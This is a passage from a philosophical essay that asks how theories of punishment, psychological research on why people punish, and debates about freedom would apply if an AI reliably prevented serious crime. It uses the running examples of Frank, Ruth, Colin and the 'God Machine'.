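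Another communicative theorist, Andrew von Hirsch, gives hard treatment a more modest purpose. The court's censure appeals to people's moral sense, but people are fallible, and some also need a selfish reason to obey the law, which the prospect of prison provides. Today, von Hirsch and Duff can both support a system that condemns offenders and also burdens them. With a perfect preventive AI, nobody would need the selfish reason any more, at least for the crimes the AI prevents. Von Hirsch could then justify only the condemnation, while Duff could still ask for penance.

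Ruth, the victim of a blocked attempt, has no wound, but she has watched her oldest friend try to stab her. Jean Hampton thought that a wrongdoer makes a false claim about his victim's worth by acting as though he were her superior and could use her as he liked, and that punishment corrects the claim by defeating him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that what is wrong with rape is the rape itself, not the message it sends. This objection is strong when a victim has suffered a terrible injury, but weaker in Ruth's case, because the insult is most of what happened to her. Hampton's theory may therefore suit a world with a preventive AI better than it suits ours.

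On the other hand, the drone has already defeated Colin in front of Ruth. It would have protected him from her in the same way, which is quite a good demonstration that they are equals. But it doesn't show that he was in the wrong. A court could declare that, and it is hard to see why he would also need to spend years in prison for people to believe it.

Ruth is probably not *owed* Colin's suffering. Retributivists usually think that a wrongdoer deserves punishment because of what he did, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that treating a failure to punish him as a wrong to the victim confuses retribution with vengeance. Ruth has a much better claim to a public statement of what happened. The encyclopedia argues that describing a rape or beating as a mere conflict between two people would betray the victim. If everyone treated Colin's attack as minor because the drone worked,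 Ruth could reasonably feel that nobody was on her side.

### No punishment for anyone

The blogger Philosophy Bear argued in 2026 for aiming to abolish all punishment, which goes further than most prison abolitionists do. The blogger accepts that some punishment is necessary for now and that nobody knows whether it can ever fall to zero. The aim is to keep reducing how often people punish each other and, above all, how severely.

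Philosophy Bear accepts that people can deserve things, and thinks everyone deserves to be happy, including Frank and the rapist on the tropical island. Most people believe that human beings deserve happiness by default, just because they are human. Anyone who claims that a person can forfeit this has to explain how.

Victims, on this view, mostly need things that punishment doesn't provide. Philosophy Bear, who has been a victim, though not of the worst kind of wrong, wanted time, help and vindication. Vindication meant other people affirming that something bad had happened and acting to stop it happening again. A sincere admission from the wrongdoer would also have been good, but punishing him was never likely to produce one. Philosophy Bear says that the UK spends about 42 times as much on prisons and probation as on compensating victims. Spending on prisons also protects people, so this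 doesn't prove that the money is in the wrong place. But the imbalance would be much harder to defend if an AI provided that protection.

The tropical island example can test this view. In it, the rapist never admits anything to his victim, and the state publishes lies about where he is. Suppose instead that he confesses in public, apologises sincerely, gives her most of his money and only then moves to the island. Many people would probably find this less outrageous. If so, part of what bothered them was the lack of recognition rather than the lack of pain. Some would still want him to suffer, and Philosophy Bear has no argument that would force them to change their minds.

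Duff thinks punishment can restore an offender's standing in the community. Philosophy Bear thinks it almost never does, because people see punishment as a reason to look down on someone. Philosophy Bear grants that Duff is describing an ideal system, but suspects that creating one would be as ambitious as abolishing punishment. Philosophy Bear seems right that existing prisons rarely restore an offender's standing, but it is less clear that a hundred hours spent repairing a playground would also fail to do so.

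Technology matters a great deal to this proposal. Philosophy Bear thinks many abolitionists ignore the fact that even a utopia would contain some dangerous people, and suggests slap-drones as a first step. The essay admits that a slap-drone would still be a punishment. An AI that protected everybody from everybody would not be, because it would restrain people without regard to what they had done. It would come closer to the blogger's goal than the drone does. (The essay's postscript warns that the same inventions could keep tyrants safe, and that it may be better to develop them slowly.)

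In the comments, a reader suggested to Philosophy Bear that better technology might make people see prisons the way many now see executions. Executions once seemed necessary to protect people from murderers. Prisons made them unnecessary for that purpose, and many people now feel queasy even about executions that happened long ago. Philosophy Bear broadly agreed. But some countries with plenty of prisons still execute murderers, so making a punishment unnecessary for safety doesn't always end it.

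### Quarantine without anyone to isolate

Pereboom and Caruso reject the kind of desert that Philosophy Bear wants to keep and make generous. Pereboom calls it *basic* desert, which means deserving blame just for knowingly doing wrong, whether or not the blame does any good. In *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, Caruso illustrates it with an all-knowing judge who rewards or punishes people after they die, when this can no longer affect what anyone does. Anyone who thinks the judge should treat a murderer any worse than other people believes in basic desert. Caruso does not, because he thinks people's characters and choices ultimately result from things outside their control. Frank's remaining sixteen years would be like this afterlife, since nothing that happened to him could make anyone safer.

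Their alternative is the quarantine model. Caruso argues that people's right to protect themselves lets them confine a dangerous criminal, just as it lets them isolate someone with a dangerous infection, even if no one ever deserves punishment. They have to use the least restrictive method that keeps people safe, try to rehabilitate him, and avoid making his life worse than safety requires. For some minor crimes, they could perhaps do no more than monitor the offender.

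Under this theory, the government must let Frank go if an AI has made him harmless. Caruso says that quarantine is for emergencies, and that a health system that needs it has already failed at its main job, preventing outbreaks. A preventive AI would be more like a vaccine that always works. But Caruso also wants governments to tackle the causes of crime, such as poverty, homelessness and addiction, and an AI that stopped a hungry man from stealing bread would do nothing about his hunger or poverty.

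Vilhauer reaches a similar position from Kant's own doubts about free will. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant said that the real merit and guilt of people's actions are hidden from us, so nobody can judge those actions with complete justice. Vilhauer therefore asks what rules people would choose if they thought they were as likely to be punished as to be protected by punishment. They would try hard to prevent crime in other ways, such as free therapy and better jobs. If they had an AI that made Frank's imprisonment useless, they would presumably let him out, since any of them might be Frank.

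The philosopher Saul Smilansky thinks that people who deny that anyone deserves punishment can't run a justice system. In *Hard Determinism and Punishment* (2011), he argued that they would have to replace punishment with "funishment". As Kimberly Ferzan explains in a review on the legal website Jotwell, if criminals don't deserve to suffer, society confines them purely for its own benefit and has to compensate them, much as it would have to pay for land it took to build a road. The prisons would need secure walls, but inside they would have to resemble five-star hotels. This would make crime more attractive, so the number of criminals would grow, and law-abiding people would have to pay to keep them in comfort.

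Smilansky (2024), in *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble*, argues that even without desert there can be injustice, and people can be owed compensation for it. In his view, people are innocent unless they become guilty through their own free actions. If nobody can become guilty, everybody stays innocent, and it is still unjust to lock up an innocent person without compensating him.

Smilansky's objection to quarantine depends on the fact that the authorities currently have to confine dangerous people and deter others. In the example of Leo and the bicycle, perfect compensation means that he would be no worse off in the hotel than at home, so the penalty S is zero and won't deter him from stealing something worth £1,000. But if an AI blocks every theft, he has nothing to gain, and there is no need to deter him or put him in a hotel. The objection therefore fails if the AI is perfect.

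The case for punishment returns if the AI sometimes fails, because Leo may then keep trying to do harm unless failed attempts have unpleasant consequences. His cousin, whose jammer always blocks the AI, is a bigger problem. The authorities would have to confine her or watch her closely, and if they fully compensated her for this, she would have no reason to stop. Keeping a few people like her in luxury hotels wouldn't cost very much, but it would not deter others who could build jammers, since the worst they could expect would be a comfortable stay at no charge.

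The government may also owe Frank compensation for the four years he has already served. If he never deserved them, then by Smilansky's reasoning he has a claim to a large payment. With a perfect AI, the government could pay it without causing any new murders. The victim's family would be appalled, and anyone who denies basic desert would have to tell them that Frank was owed the money.

Smilansky also raises objections unrelated to prisons. He argues that people will try less hard to behave well if they know they will always have an excuse afterwards. A preventive AI would limit the harm this could do, but people could still break promises and cheat on their taxes. He also describes a mother who struggles through decades of poverty to raise her children. If nobody deserves blame, she doesn't deserve credit either, except in the sense that a car deserves credit for being fast. An AI that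 abolished crime would not make up for that loss.

Treating people as dangerous rather than guilty can also be insulting. Hegel and Herbert Morris said that wrongdoers have a *right* to be punished, meaning a right to be treated as responsible people rather than as sick or dangerous animals. One of Philosophy Bear's readers similarly would prefer a public flogging to some futuristic lobotomy. But this doesn't give Frank a reason to ask for sixteen more years, because a court can treat him as responsible by telling him that he did wrong and expecting him to answer for it.

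The table shows what these views imply if an AI reliably prevents serious harm but leaves people free to commit minor wrongs, such as the electrician's tax evasion. It assumes that the person whose attempt the AI blocked really was trying to succeed.

| View | People convicted before the AI | Blocked attempts | Completed minor wrongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only prevention justifies punishment | Release them | No need to punish | Punish if that prevents more harm than it causes |
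| Wrongdoers deserve to suffer | They should finish their sentences, unless the cost is too high | Punish, perhaps as severely as a completed crime | Punish lightly |
| Punishment is penance | Replace most of the remaining prison time with something like community service | Condemn in court and require some penance | Condemn, with a small burden |
| Punishment is censure, backed up by deterrence | Let the verdict stand but end the prison sentence | Condemn in court and do nothing more | Condemn, with a small penalty to deter others |
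| Everyone deserves happiness | Release them and help them rejoin society | Acknowledge the wrong and support the victim | Punish as little as possible, aiming at zero |
| Nobody has basic desert, but quarantine is allowed | Release them, since they are no longer dangerous | Offer help, without confinement | Monitor at most, and tackle the causes |

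## Would people still want to punish if serious harm became rare?

Frank's future would depend on voters and politicians, who may not care which theory of punishment is right. If most people want him to stay in prison, he will probably stay there, even if an AI has made him harmless and nobody can give a good reason for keeping him. A preventive AI should make people lose interest in punishment if they want it for safety, but it may change very little if they want wrongdoers to suffer.

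Asking people directly doesn't help much, because they tend to agree with every reason for punishment that a survey offers and may not know which reasons actually influence them. Psychologists have therefore studied what changes the punishments people choose.

### What makes a sentence longer

Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, gave Princeton students short descriptions of a crime and asked how severely to punish it. They varied some details that matter for desert but not deterrence, and others for which the reverse is true. In their first study, with 336 students, the criminal had either embezzled money from his employer or illegally dumped toxic waste to increase his profits. In another version, he was always an embezzler who either sent the money to the company's underpaid factory workers overseas or spent it on luxuries and gambling debts.

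To test for deterrence, the researchers varied how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get. As in the example of Leo and the bicycle, a crime that the police rarely detect needs a larger penalty to deter it.

The worse crimes and motives raised the average punishment from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, or from several months in jail to just over a year. Detection and publicity made no difference. A second study, with 329 students, had the same result, even though the students had noticed how hard the crime was to detect.

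Ninety-six of those students then sentenced the same criminal twice more, once according to what he deserved and once to deter others. The sentences based on what he deserved were almost identical to their original ones. The sentences meant to deter were longer, whether or not the crime was easy to detect.

In a third study, 351 students said what a company should do about an embezzler it had not yet identified. They wanted it to spend more on preventing future embezzlement than on catching him. Once he was caught, though, the sentences they gave him depended on his motives, not on how easy the crime was to detect.

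Carlsmith and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that people think about deterrence when they consider crime in general and about what a criminal deserves when they consider a particular case. If so, voters might agree that prisons no longer serve any purpose and then be furious when the government releases a particular prisoner. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found a similar conflict in two nationally representative samples, in which people supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected the consequences of those laws.

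The 2002 studies are limited because all the participants were students at one university, judging white-collar crimes that few of them had any reason to fear. A bigger problem here is that none of the stories was set in a world without the danger of further crime. A student might think that embezzlers should go to prison mainly because prison discourages embezzlement, and then adjust the sentence according to how wicked a particular embezzler was. Her sentences would vary with desert even though she supported prison mainly for deterrence. If there were nothing left to deter, she might make all of them much shorter.

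### Offenders who are no longer dangerous

A better test varies how dangerous the offender is. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson, 2000) reports two such experiments, the first with 54 university students. They varied how serious the offence was and how likely the offender was to commit similar ones in future. People gave longer sentences for more serious offences, but the risk of reoffending had no effect on the sentences they gave.

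This is closer to Frank's situation, but a low risk remains. As with the rapist on his tropical island, people may not believe that the danger has gone, or may think that even a small chance of harm is too much. They may also want to punish the offender to deter others, who are as dangerous as ever.

Other research suggests that safety does matter to people. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein's *Putting Desert in Its Place* reports that, for all but the most serious crimes, people are willing to depart from the punishment an offender deserves if there is another way to prevent crime. Preventive technology might therefore lead people to accept milder punishments for burglary, but probably not for a murder like Frank's. *Punishment*, a review article, cites evidence that people are more likely to pay to punish someone who cheated a stranger if they think that person would cheat them too. A preventive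 AI would give them less reason to expect that, at least for the wrongs it prevents.

### Punishment that nobody hears about

Another way to separate the motives is to keep the punishment secret from the person punished, since it can't teach him a lesson if he never finds out. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, tried this in Zurich with real money and 111 male punishers, whose average age was 23.

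In every game, the punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied this money by a number between two and six. The trustee then returned none, a quarter or half of it to one of the two players, while a computer decided how much the other got back. Finally, the punisher received another 5 francs and could spend some or all of it to reduce the trustee's earnings by two francs for every franc spent.

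In some games the trustee would get a message about the punishment. In others he would not, and because he didn't know how much money he had started with, he couldn't tell from his final payment whether he had been punished. The punishers had to pass a quiz to show that they understood this. Each played 54 games with different strangers, so none could gain by improving a trustee's behaviour.

The men punished trustees who returned nothing more than generous ones, even in secret. They punished less when a computer had chosen the unfair amount, so they weren't simply trying to make everyone's earnings more equal. But they punished unfair trustees more often, and spent more on it, when the trustee would find out. They seem to have wanted both to hurt him and to tell him that he had behaved badly. (The two are hard to separate, since being told may also hurt.)

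Punishers wanted secret retribution more when the trustee had cheated them than when he had cheated the bystander. This matters for Frank because most of the people who would decide whether to release him never knew his victim.

Afterwards the men rated their own motives on a five-point scale, giving deterrence an average of 3.1 and retribution 1.8. Those who reported stronger retributive motives did not punish more in secret. So people may sincerely tell a pollster that they want criminals in prison only for safety, yet still want them there when everyone is safe.

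The quiz shows that the men understood the rules, but they may still have felt as they would in everyday life, where people usually find out when someone punishes them. A man who has been getting angry at cheats for 23 years won't necessarily stop because an experimenter has explained that punishing them is pointless. If his anger is a habit he learned in a world where punishment was useful, it might fade after many years in a world where punishment wasn't, but an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show whether it would.

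### Later studies

*What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?*, a 2022 editorial, introduces nine new studies of whether people punish mainly for retribution. All the researchers registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Most of the studies supported the idea, and a combined analysis found a small to medium effect.

One study repeated the first Carlsmith experiment with everyday misbehaviour. People again responded to how bad the behaviour was, but not to whether others would see the punishment. In a study of tax evasion, which a preventive AI might well leave alone, people's decisions depended more on whether the evasion was intentional than on how hard it was to detect. A third study used a game like the one in Zurich. Its players punished most in the hidden condition, whereas the men in Zurich had punished more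 in the open one.

Two of the nine studies fit less well. In one, children of about nine thought that retributive and useful punishments were equally appropriate for a misbehaving pupil. Perhaps adults learn to prefer retribution, and people who grew up with a preventive AI might not. In the other, Aharoni and colleagues varied whether an offender had understood that he was wrong and whether he had suffered from his punishment. People wanted a lighter sentence if he understood, regardless of how much he had suffered, and a harsher one if he did not, especially if he had suffered little.

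The study by Aharoni and colleagues is the most encouraging for people who want to replace prison with public condemnation. If Frank publicly admitted that he had done a terrible thing, and people believed him, fewer of them might insist on another sixteen years. An AI that made him harmless would not give them that admission.

Some people even want to punish machines. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes studies by Lima and colleagues in which people wanted to punish an AI that had caused harm. They doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence, but thought it might reform the AI. In another experiment, a computer program divided money unfairly, and participants gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less. They later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. At least some of the urge to punish must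 therefore be independent of whether punishment achieves anything.

### The society of saints

People might also find new things to punish. In 1895 Durkheim imagined a society of saints. Nobody there would commit what we call crimes, but small faults that ordinary people overlook would cause as much scandal as crimes do elsewhere. Durkheim thought that if the saints had the power to punish, they would treat these faults as crimes. Similarly, if an AI prevented violence such as stabbings, courts might start trying people for betraying their friends.

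Durkheim expected this because he thought the same respect for other people's property makes us condemn both theft and petty dishonesty, but is strong enough to make us treat only theft as a crime. For theft to disappear, everyone would have to feel this respect more strongly, and they would then be more shocked by petty dishonesty too.

But an AI could stop theft without making anyone more honest. Leo would still want the bicycle, and his neighbours would feel much as they do now about someone who keeps the extra change a shopkeeper gives him by mistake. Durkheim's argument is about people who have become better, so it doesn't apply to people who don't steal only because a machine stops them. To predict that they would start punishing lesser wrongs, one has to show that people become stricter just because serious wrongs are rare.

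### Blue dots, faces and unethical proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports an effect of this kind in seven studies. In the simplest study, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200. These students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at 50% did not change how they judged the dots.

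The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and even when the researchers paid them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, students became less willing to call a dot blue.

In a test closer to crime, the researchers then showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces and asked whether each person was a threat. As threatening faces became rarer, students began to see a threat in faces that had seemed harmless. In the last study, 84 students played members of an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 proposals for experiments. Some proposals were clearly fine, such as asking people to list cities they would like to visit. Others were clearly unethical, such as asking them to lick frozen human faeces. The rest were ambiguous, such as giving people a plant described as a remedy for itching that would actually make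 them itch. When the unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

If the same thing happened outside the laboratory, people might begin to treat a shove in a queue as a serious assault after a few years without stabbings. Levari and colleagues mention that a 1960 dictionary defined aggression as an unprovoked attack or invasion, while some people now use the word for failing to make enough eye contact. Other concepts, such as bullying and trauma, have also expanded. But words change meaning for many reasons, and people may have learned that some things they used to ignore do real harm.

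The experiments only modestly support predictions about whole societies. Students judged hundreds of cases in one sitting, whereas a society would adjust over decades, with laws, courts and newspapers involved. The students also only had to press a key, and calling a face threatening is a much less serious decision than sending someone to prison. Their judgments changed mostly in borderline cases, and nothing in the results suggests that people would start rejecting a study about holiday plans. A society without murder might therefore become stricter about shoving, but the results give no reason to expect it to imprison people for rudeness.

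In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that the effect can reverse. They ran a similar dot test online and analysed 51 people's answers. Without feedback, people called more dots blue as blue dots became rare, as before. When they were told after every dot whether they were right, they called *fewer* dots blue. Lyu and colleagues think that people without feedback may notice that they rarely say "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that they are calling too many purple dots blue and become more cautious about saying "blue".

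Feedback is harder to get on moral questions than on colors. An experimenter can decide where blue ends, but nobody can look up whether Ruth's betrayal was bad enough to deserve punishment. A court can get some feedback, because a higher court may overturn its decisions. But if all the judges became stricter together, the higher courts would presumably agree with them.

It is also unclear how widespread the effect is. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point out that it seems to occur when people judge the size of women's bodies but not men's, which suggests that social expectations matter. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that some people, particularly older adults, don't show it. Findings from Harvard students may therefore not apply to judges, who tend to be considerably older.

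In March 2026 a psychologist wrote on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page where researchers propose studies to repeat, that he had reproduced the result of the first dot study. But a student he supervised had failed to find the effect with new participants online, and he was looking for others to help him try again. Lyu and colleagues did find the effect online when they gave no feedback, so one failure isn't a strong reason to dismiss it.

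How the AI prevents harm determines whether serious wrongs would become rare enough to produce the effect. Under the God Machine, nobody would try to stab anyone. If the AI instead used drones to catch attackers' wrists, Ruth's neighbours might still hear about an attempted stabbing every week, and an ordinary shove would look as minor to them as it does now.

### Crime and prison in the United States

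The United States has already had a large fall in crime, though a much smaller one than a preventive AI would bring. According to federal statistics, reported violent crime fell from a peak of about 760 offences per 100,000 people in 1991 to about 460 in 2008. Over the same period, the number of people serving sentences in state and federal prisons rose from about 310 to just over 500 per 100,000, which at first sight suggests that Americans wanted more punishment even as crime fell.

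But a prison population can rise without anyone becoming more punitive. Suppose courts send 1,000 people to prison each year for two years each, so there are 2,000 prisoners. Legislators then double the sentence to four years, crime falls, and courts send only 600 people to prison each year. After four years there will be 2,400 prisoners, even if the public has lost interest in punishment. American courts did keep people in prison for longer, and they imprisoned a larger share of the people police arrested. Legislators had written many of the harsher laws, including California's three-strikes law of 1994, while crime was high or had just begun to fall. Imprisonment may also have caused some of the fall in crime by keeping offenders off the streets.

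The prison population did eventually shrink. By the end of 2023, there were about 360 sentenced prisoners per 100,000 people, but that rate was still higher than in 1991. Reported violent crime had fallen to less than half its peak by 2024, at about 360 crimes per 100,000 people. If prisons emptied this slowly after a preventive AI arrived, Frank might still serve his whole sentence.

Polls are a better guide to what people wanted. In the early 1990s, about four in five Americans said the justice system was not tough enough on crime. By 2020, only about two in five did. The share rose again after murders increased sharply during the pandemic. So the demand for harsher treatment seems to fall when crime falls, although other things changed too. It might have fallen faster if people had known crime was falling, but in most years a majority told pollsters it was rising. People might be just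 as slow to notice that a preventive AI was working, especially if it worked silently.

Crime is a weaker explanation for why some people are more punitive than others. Carlsmith and colleagues cite a study by Tyler and Weber in which people's fear of crime, opinion of the crime rate and experience as victims did not strongly predict how punitive they were. This doesn't contradict the polls, because a harsh person may stay harsher than her neighbours all her life while all of them become milder as crime falls.

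Some people probably wouldn't change their minds. Carlsmith and colleagues also describe research on Americans who supported the death penalty and said deterrence was their reason. When researchers showed them strong evidence that it did not deter murderers, they went on supporting it. Some of the voters who say Frank has to stay in prison to keep everyone safe would presumably still want him there after ten years without a murder.

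## Would people lose freedom or moral judgement if they could not do serious wrong?

The law forbids Colin to kill Ruth but leaves him able to do it. If he thinks it over and decides not to, his decision matters. A preventive AI would either make the decision for him or ensure that it made no difference. Someone who thinks punishment is cruel and often useless may still feel that the threat of prison treats people better in this one respect. Under such an AI, people might be less free, and they might also get worse at telling right from wrong because they would have less need to.

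### Free to fall

*Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) takes its main idea from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". God could have made them unable to fall, but then they would not have been free. Harris thinks freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it, and he writes that "there is no virtue in doing what you must". A woman may know that she ought to visit her sick aunt and still stay at home. If she goes, she deserves some credit, because she might not have gone.

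The prison chaplain in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* has a similar worry. Alex, a violent teenager, undergoes a treatment that makes him feel sick whenever he is about to hurt someone. The chaplain's main objection is that the treatment stops Alex from doing wrong by taking away his ability to make moral choices. *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* (Brownsword, 2006) suggests that the chaplain would even say that choosing to do wrong is better than being conditioned to do right. Brownsword mostly agrees with the chaplain but thinks this goes too far, because people have to be alive before they can lead moral lives. He would say only that choosing to do right, for the right reason, is better than doing right through conditioning. Hardly anyone would disagree with that, but it doesn't settle what to do about Alex, who was not going to choose to do right.

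Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, thinks the chaplain has misdescribed the treatment, because Alex can still decide to attack people but can't carry out the decision. Pugh distinguishes the freedom to choose from the freedom to act, and finds that Harris sometimes means one and sometimes the other. The God Machine would take away Colin's freedom to choose murder, whereas the drone that catches his wrist takes away only his freedom to act on that choice. His decision to stab Ruth is therefore as wicked, and her decision not to stab him as decent, as they would be without the drone.

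This difference would shrink once everyone knew about the drones, since Colin could hardly try to kill Ruth if he was sure he would fail. Pugh cites Aristotle's point that people make rational choices only about things in their power. Colin could still choose between holding on to his hatred of Ruth and trying to get over it.

### The idle mechanism

Persson and Savulescu deny that people must be able to do wrong to deserve credit for doing right. They rely on a kind of example that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Suppose Ruth is furious with Colin and thinks about poisoning his coffee. She decides against it because it would be a terrible thing to do. Unknown to her, a mechanism in her brain would have changed her mind if she had been about to choose the poison, but it never switches on.

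Ruth could not have decided to poison Colin. But she had the same thoughts as someone without the mechanism and made the same decision for the same reasons. Persson and Savulescu conclude that she deserves just as much praise. In their view, her responsibility depends on what actually led to her decision, and the mechanism had no part in that. The God Machine would be such a mechanism for everybody, and for most people it would stay idle all their lives.

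Harris replied that Ruth is like someone who is in a locked room, and so is not free to leave, but doesn't know it is locked. Persson and Savulescu accept the comparison but say that if she wants to stay, she stays freely. They add a case in which she doesn't know whether the door is locked and doesn't get up to check, because she wants to stay anyway. They think it would be strange if whether she stayed freely depended on a lock she was free to check but chose not to.

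Harris (2016) points out in a later reply, *Moral Blindness*, that the locked room goes back to John Locke, who drew a different lesson from it. Locke said that a man who stays in a locked room to talk to a friend stays voluntarily, but is not at liberty to leave. This distinction seems right, and it supports part of each side's view. Ruth spares Colin voluntarily and deserves credit for it, but she isn't free to poison him. Persson and Savulescu agree that the mechanism takes away her freedom and even her ability to do wrong. They also concede that it is not a moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve her motives.

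Harris also objected that Persson and Savulescu's view contradicts the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. But Ruth's duty is to leave the coffee alone, and she can do that. As Persson and Savulescu point out, the principle doesn't require that she also be able to do the opposite.

Harris is right that examples like Frankfurt's are highly controversial. Robert Kane and David Widerker, among others, have raised a well-known problem about what triggers the mechanism. Perhaps something in Ruth's brain settles her decision before she makes it, and the mechanism detects that. Then people who think a free choice can't be settled in advance will say that she never chose freely. If nothing settles it in advance, the mechanism can't switch on until she has decided, so she could have decided on poison, if only for an instant. But neither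 possibility shows that the mechanism reduces the credit Ruth deserves. If something in her brain settled the decision in advance, it would have done so without the mechanism too.

So people would still deserve credit for refraining from serious wrongs when the God Machine didn't intervene, at least if they didn't know about it. It would be harder to tell who deserved that credit, though. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* argues that people seem unable to justify praising themselves or anyone else for refraining from grossly immoral acts. This is a reasonable concern, because the machine alters minds without their owners noticing. Ruth may remember deciding against the poison when the machine in fact changed her mind. But people seldom praise each other for refraining from such acts, so this would be a small loss.

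If everyone knew about the machine, some people would give up on murder only because it was pointless. They would deserve no praise for that. But some people today presumably refrain from murder only because they fear prison, and they don't deserve much praise either.

### What the lost freedom is worth

Harris gives examples of freedoms that people can lose without noticing. Officials could secretly cancel the passport of someone who never tries to travel. Many seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to. The God Machine could swap the pills for sugar, and the patients could die naturally without finding out. It could also erase Harris's knowledge of Italian while he sleeps. Harris thinks it is absurd to say that these people have lost nothing until they try to use what is gone.

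These examples are convincing, but Persson and Savulescu had already granted that the machine takes away some freedom. The examples also all involve things a decent person might have good reason to do. Harris, for instance, might want to order lunch in Rome. A man who suddenly lost the ability to torture children could complain that something had interfered with his brain, but it is hard to see what use he had for it.

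Harris says he is concerned with liberty rather than praise. Pugh suggests that, for Harris, being a responsible agent means that your decisions make a real difference to how things turn out. With the God Machine running, Ruth will be alive on Friday whatever Colin is like or wants, so he can't be responsible for sparing her. This explains why even an idle machine bothers Harris. However, Colin's decisions would still affect nearly everything else about Ruth's life, including whether she has a business or a friend. Pugh also thinks Harris has to explain why the freedom to do wrong should matter more than people behaving well, and doubts that Harris's reasons are good enough.

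In a country with ten million adults and 100 murders a year, an AI that prevented murder would take one option away from ten million people, almost all of whom would never have used it. Without the AI, 100 people a year would lose every option they have. Even someone who cared only about freedom could reasonably prefer the AI. Persson and Savulescu similarly think that any value in a murderer's freedom to kill is vanishingly small compared with the harm to the victim.

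Harris writes that he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival, though he admits that he might lack the courage when the time came. That would be a brave choice about his own life, but murder victims don't choose to die for the sake of freedom, because the murderer makes that choice for them.

The two sides are partly repeating an old argument about God. Harris calls the God Machine "a million times worse than Milton's God", who allows evil for the sake of freedom. Persson and Savulescu answer with Dostoevsky's character Ivan Karamazov, who describes a couple's systematic abuse of their small daughter and asks why anyone should have to know good and evil if it requires such suffering. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to Harris, compares his view to the free-will defence, which holds that a good God would allow evil because the freedom to do it is worth more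 than the evil it leads to. If this defence works, it is also a reason not to build a God Machine, but someone who thinks a good God would have rescued the girl should presumably want an AI to rescue her too.

*Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* adds that changing people's motives doesn't always restrict their freedom. For example, an intervention might weaken a temptation to act against their own sincere judgement. If Colin lies awake wishing he could stop thinking about killing Ruth, an AI that calmed him down might make him freer. The God Machine, however, would intervene without consulting him.

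Counting options may also be the wrong way to measure freedom. *Better living through chemistry* uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are free only if nobody dominates them. A slave whose kindly master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time. The paper argues that, by this standard, even a machine that intervenes only when people choose to act immorally may make them unfree. This is a good reply to the claim that the God Machine restricts freedom only slightly, because the machine can alter any thought, and whoever controlled it could make it do so. The objection is much weaker against a knife whose blade retracts when it touches skin, since such a knife can't do much else.

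### Managing people

Herbert Morris defended the right to be punished by contrasting punishment with a system of therapy that treats every crime as a symptom. A court responds to what an offender chose to do, while a therapist in this system treats what is wrong with him until it goes away, whether or not he agrees.

P. F. Strawson described a similar contrast in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). If a friend betrays you, you resent it, and you may forgive her if she apologises. If a man in the grip of a delusion accuses you of stealing his thoughts, you probably don't resent him, but wonder how to calm him down and whether he needs a doctor. Strawson called this way of seeing someone the objective attitude. He thought that people can adopt it towards anyone for a while, but that someone who adopted it towards everybody all the time would have no ordinary human relationships.

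A preventive AI might seem to take this attitude towards everyone. Brownsword points out that lawmakers who issue rules are reasoning with citizens, more or less successfully, while those who rely on technology bypass citizens' reasoning altogether. For example, an immobiliser can stop a thief from driving a car away without anyone having to persuade him.

But people often prevent wrongs without insulting anyone. A woman who locks her front door at night isn't accusing her neighbours of burglary. Rich similarly argues that a measure which prevents a crime treats nobody like a criminal. It matters, though, whether the measure applies to everyone. Beyleveld and Brownsword think that when a state restricts one person because his profile suggests he will offend, it makes an adverse moral judgement about him before he has done anything, even if officials call it risk management. They would allow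 this only if the evidence showed beyond reasonable doubt that he would otherwise commit a crime. So giving a slap-drone to every adult might be less insulting than giving one only to the thousand people an algorithm ranks as most dangerous.

People can also ask to be restrained. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, mentions Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without going to them. The rope helped him do what he had already decided to do, so the crew weren't treating him like a child. An electorate that voted for a preventive AI would also be choosing its own restraint, but it would be imposing that restraint on the people who had voted against it too.

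Preventing a wrong also leaves people free to blame the person who attempted it. After the drone catches Colin's wrist, Ruth can shout at him, demand an explanation and refuse to forgive him, and in doing so she treats him as a responsible adult. The God Machine is more troubling because it removes Colin's decision before anyone learns of it, so Ruth can't resent it and he can't apologise. It handles him much as a tactful nurse might distract a confused patient. He would still have to answer to her for lesser wrongs, such as slashing her tyres.

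### How people learn that murder is wrong

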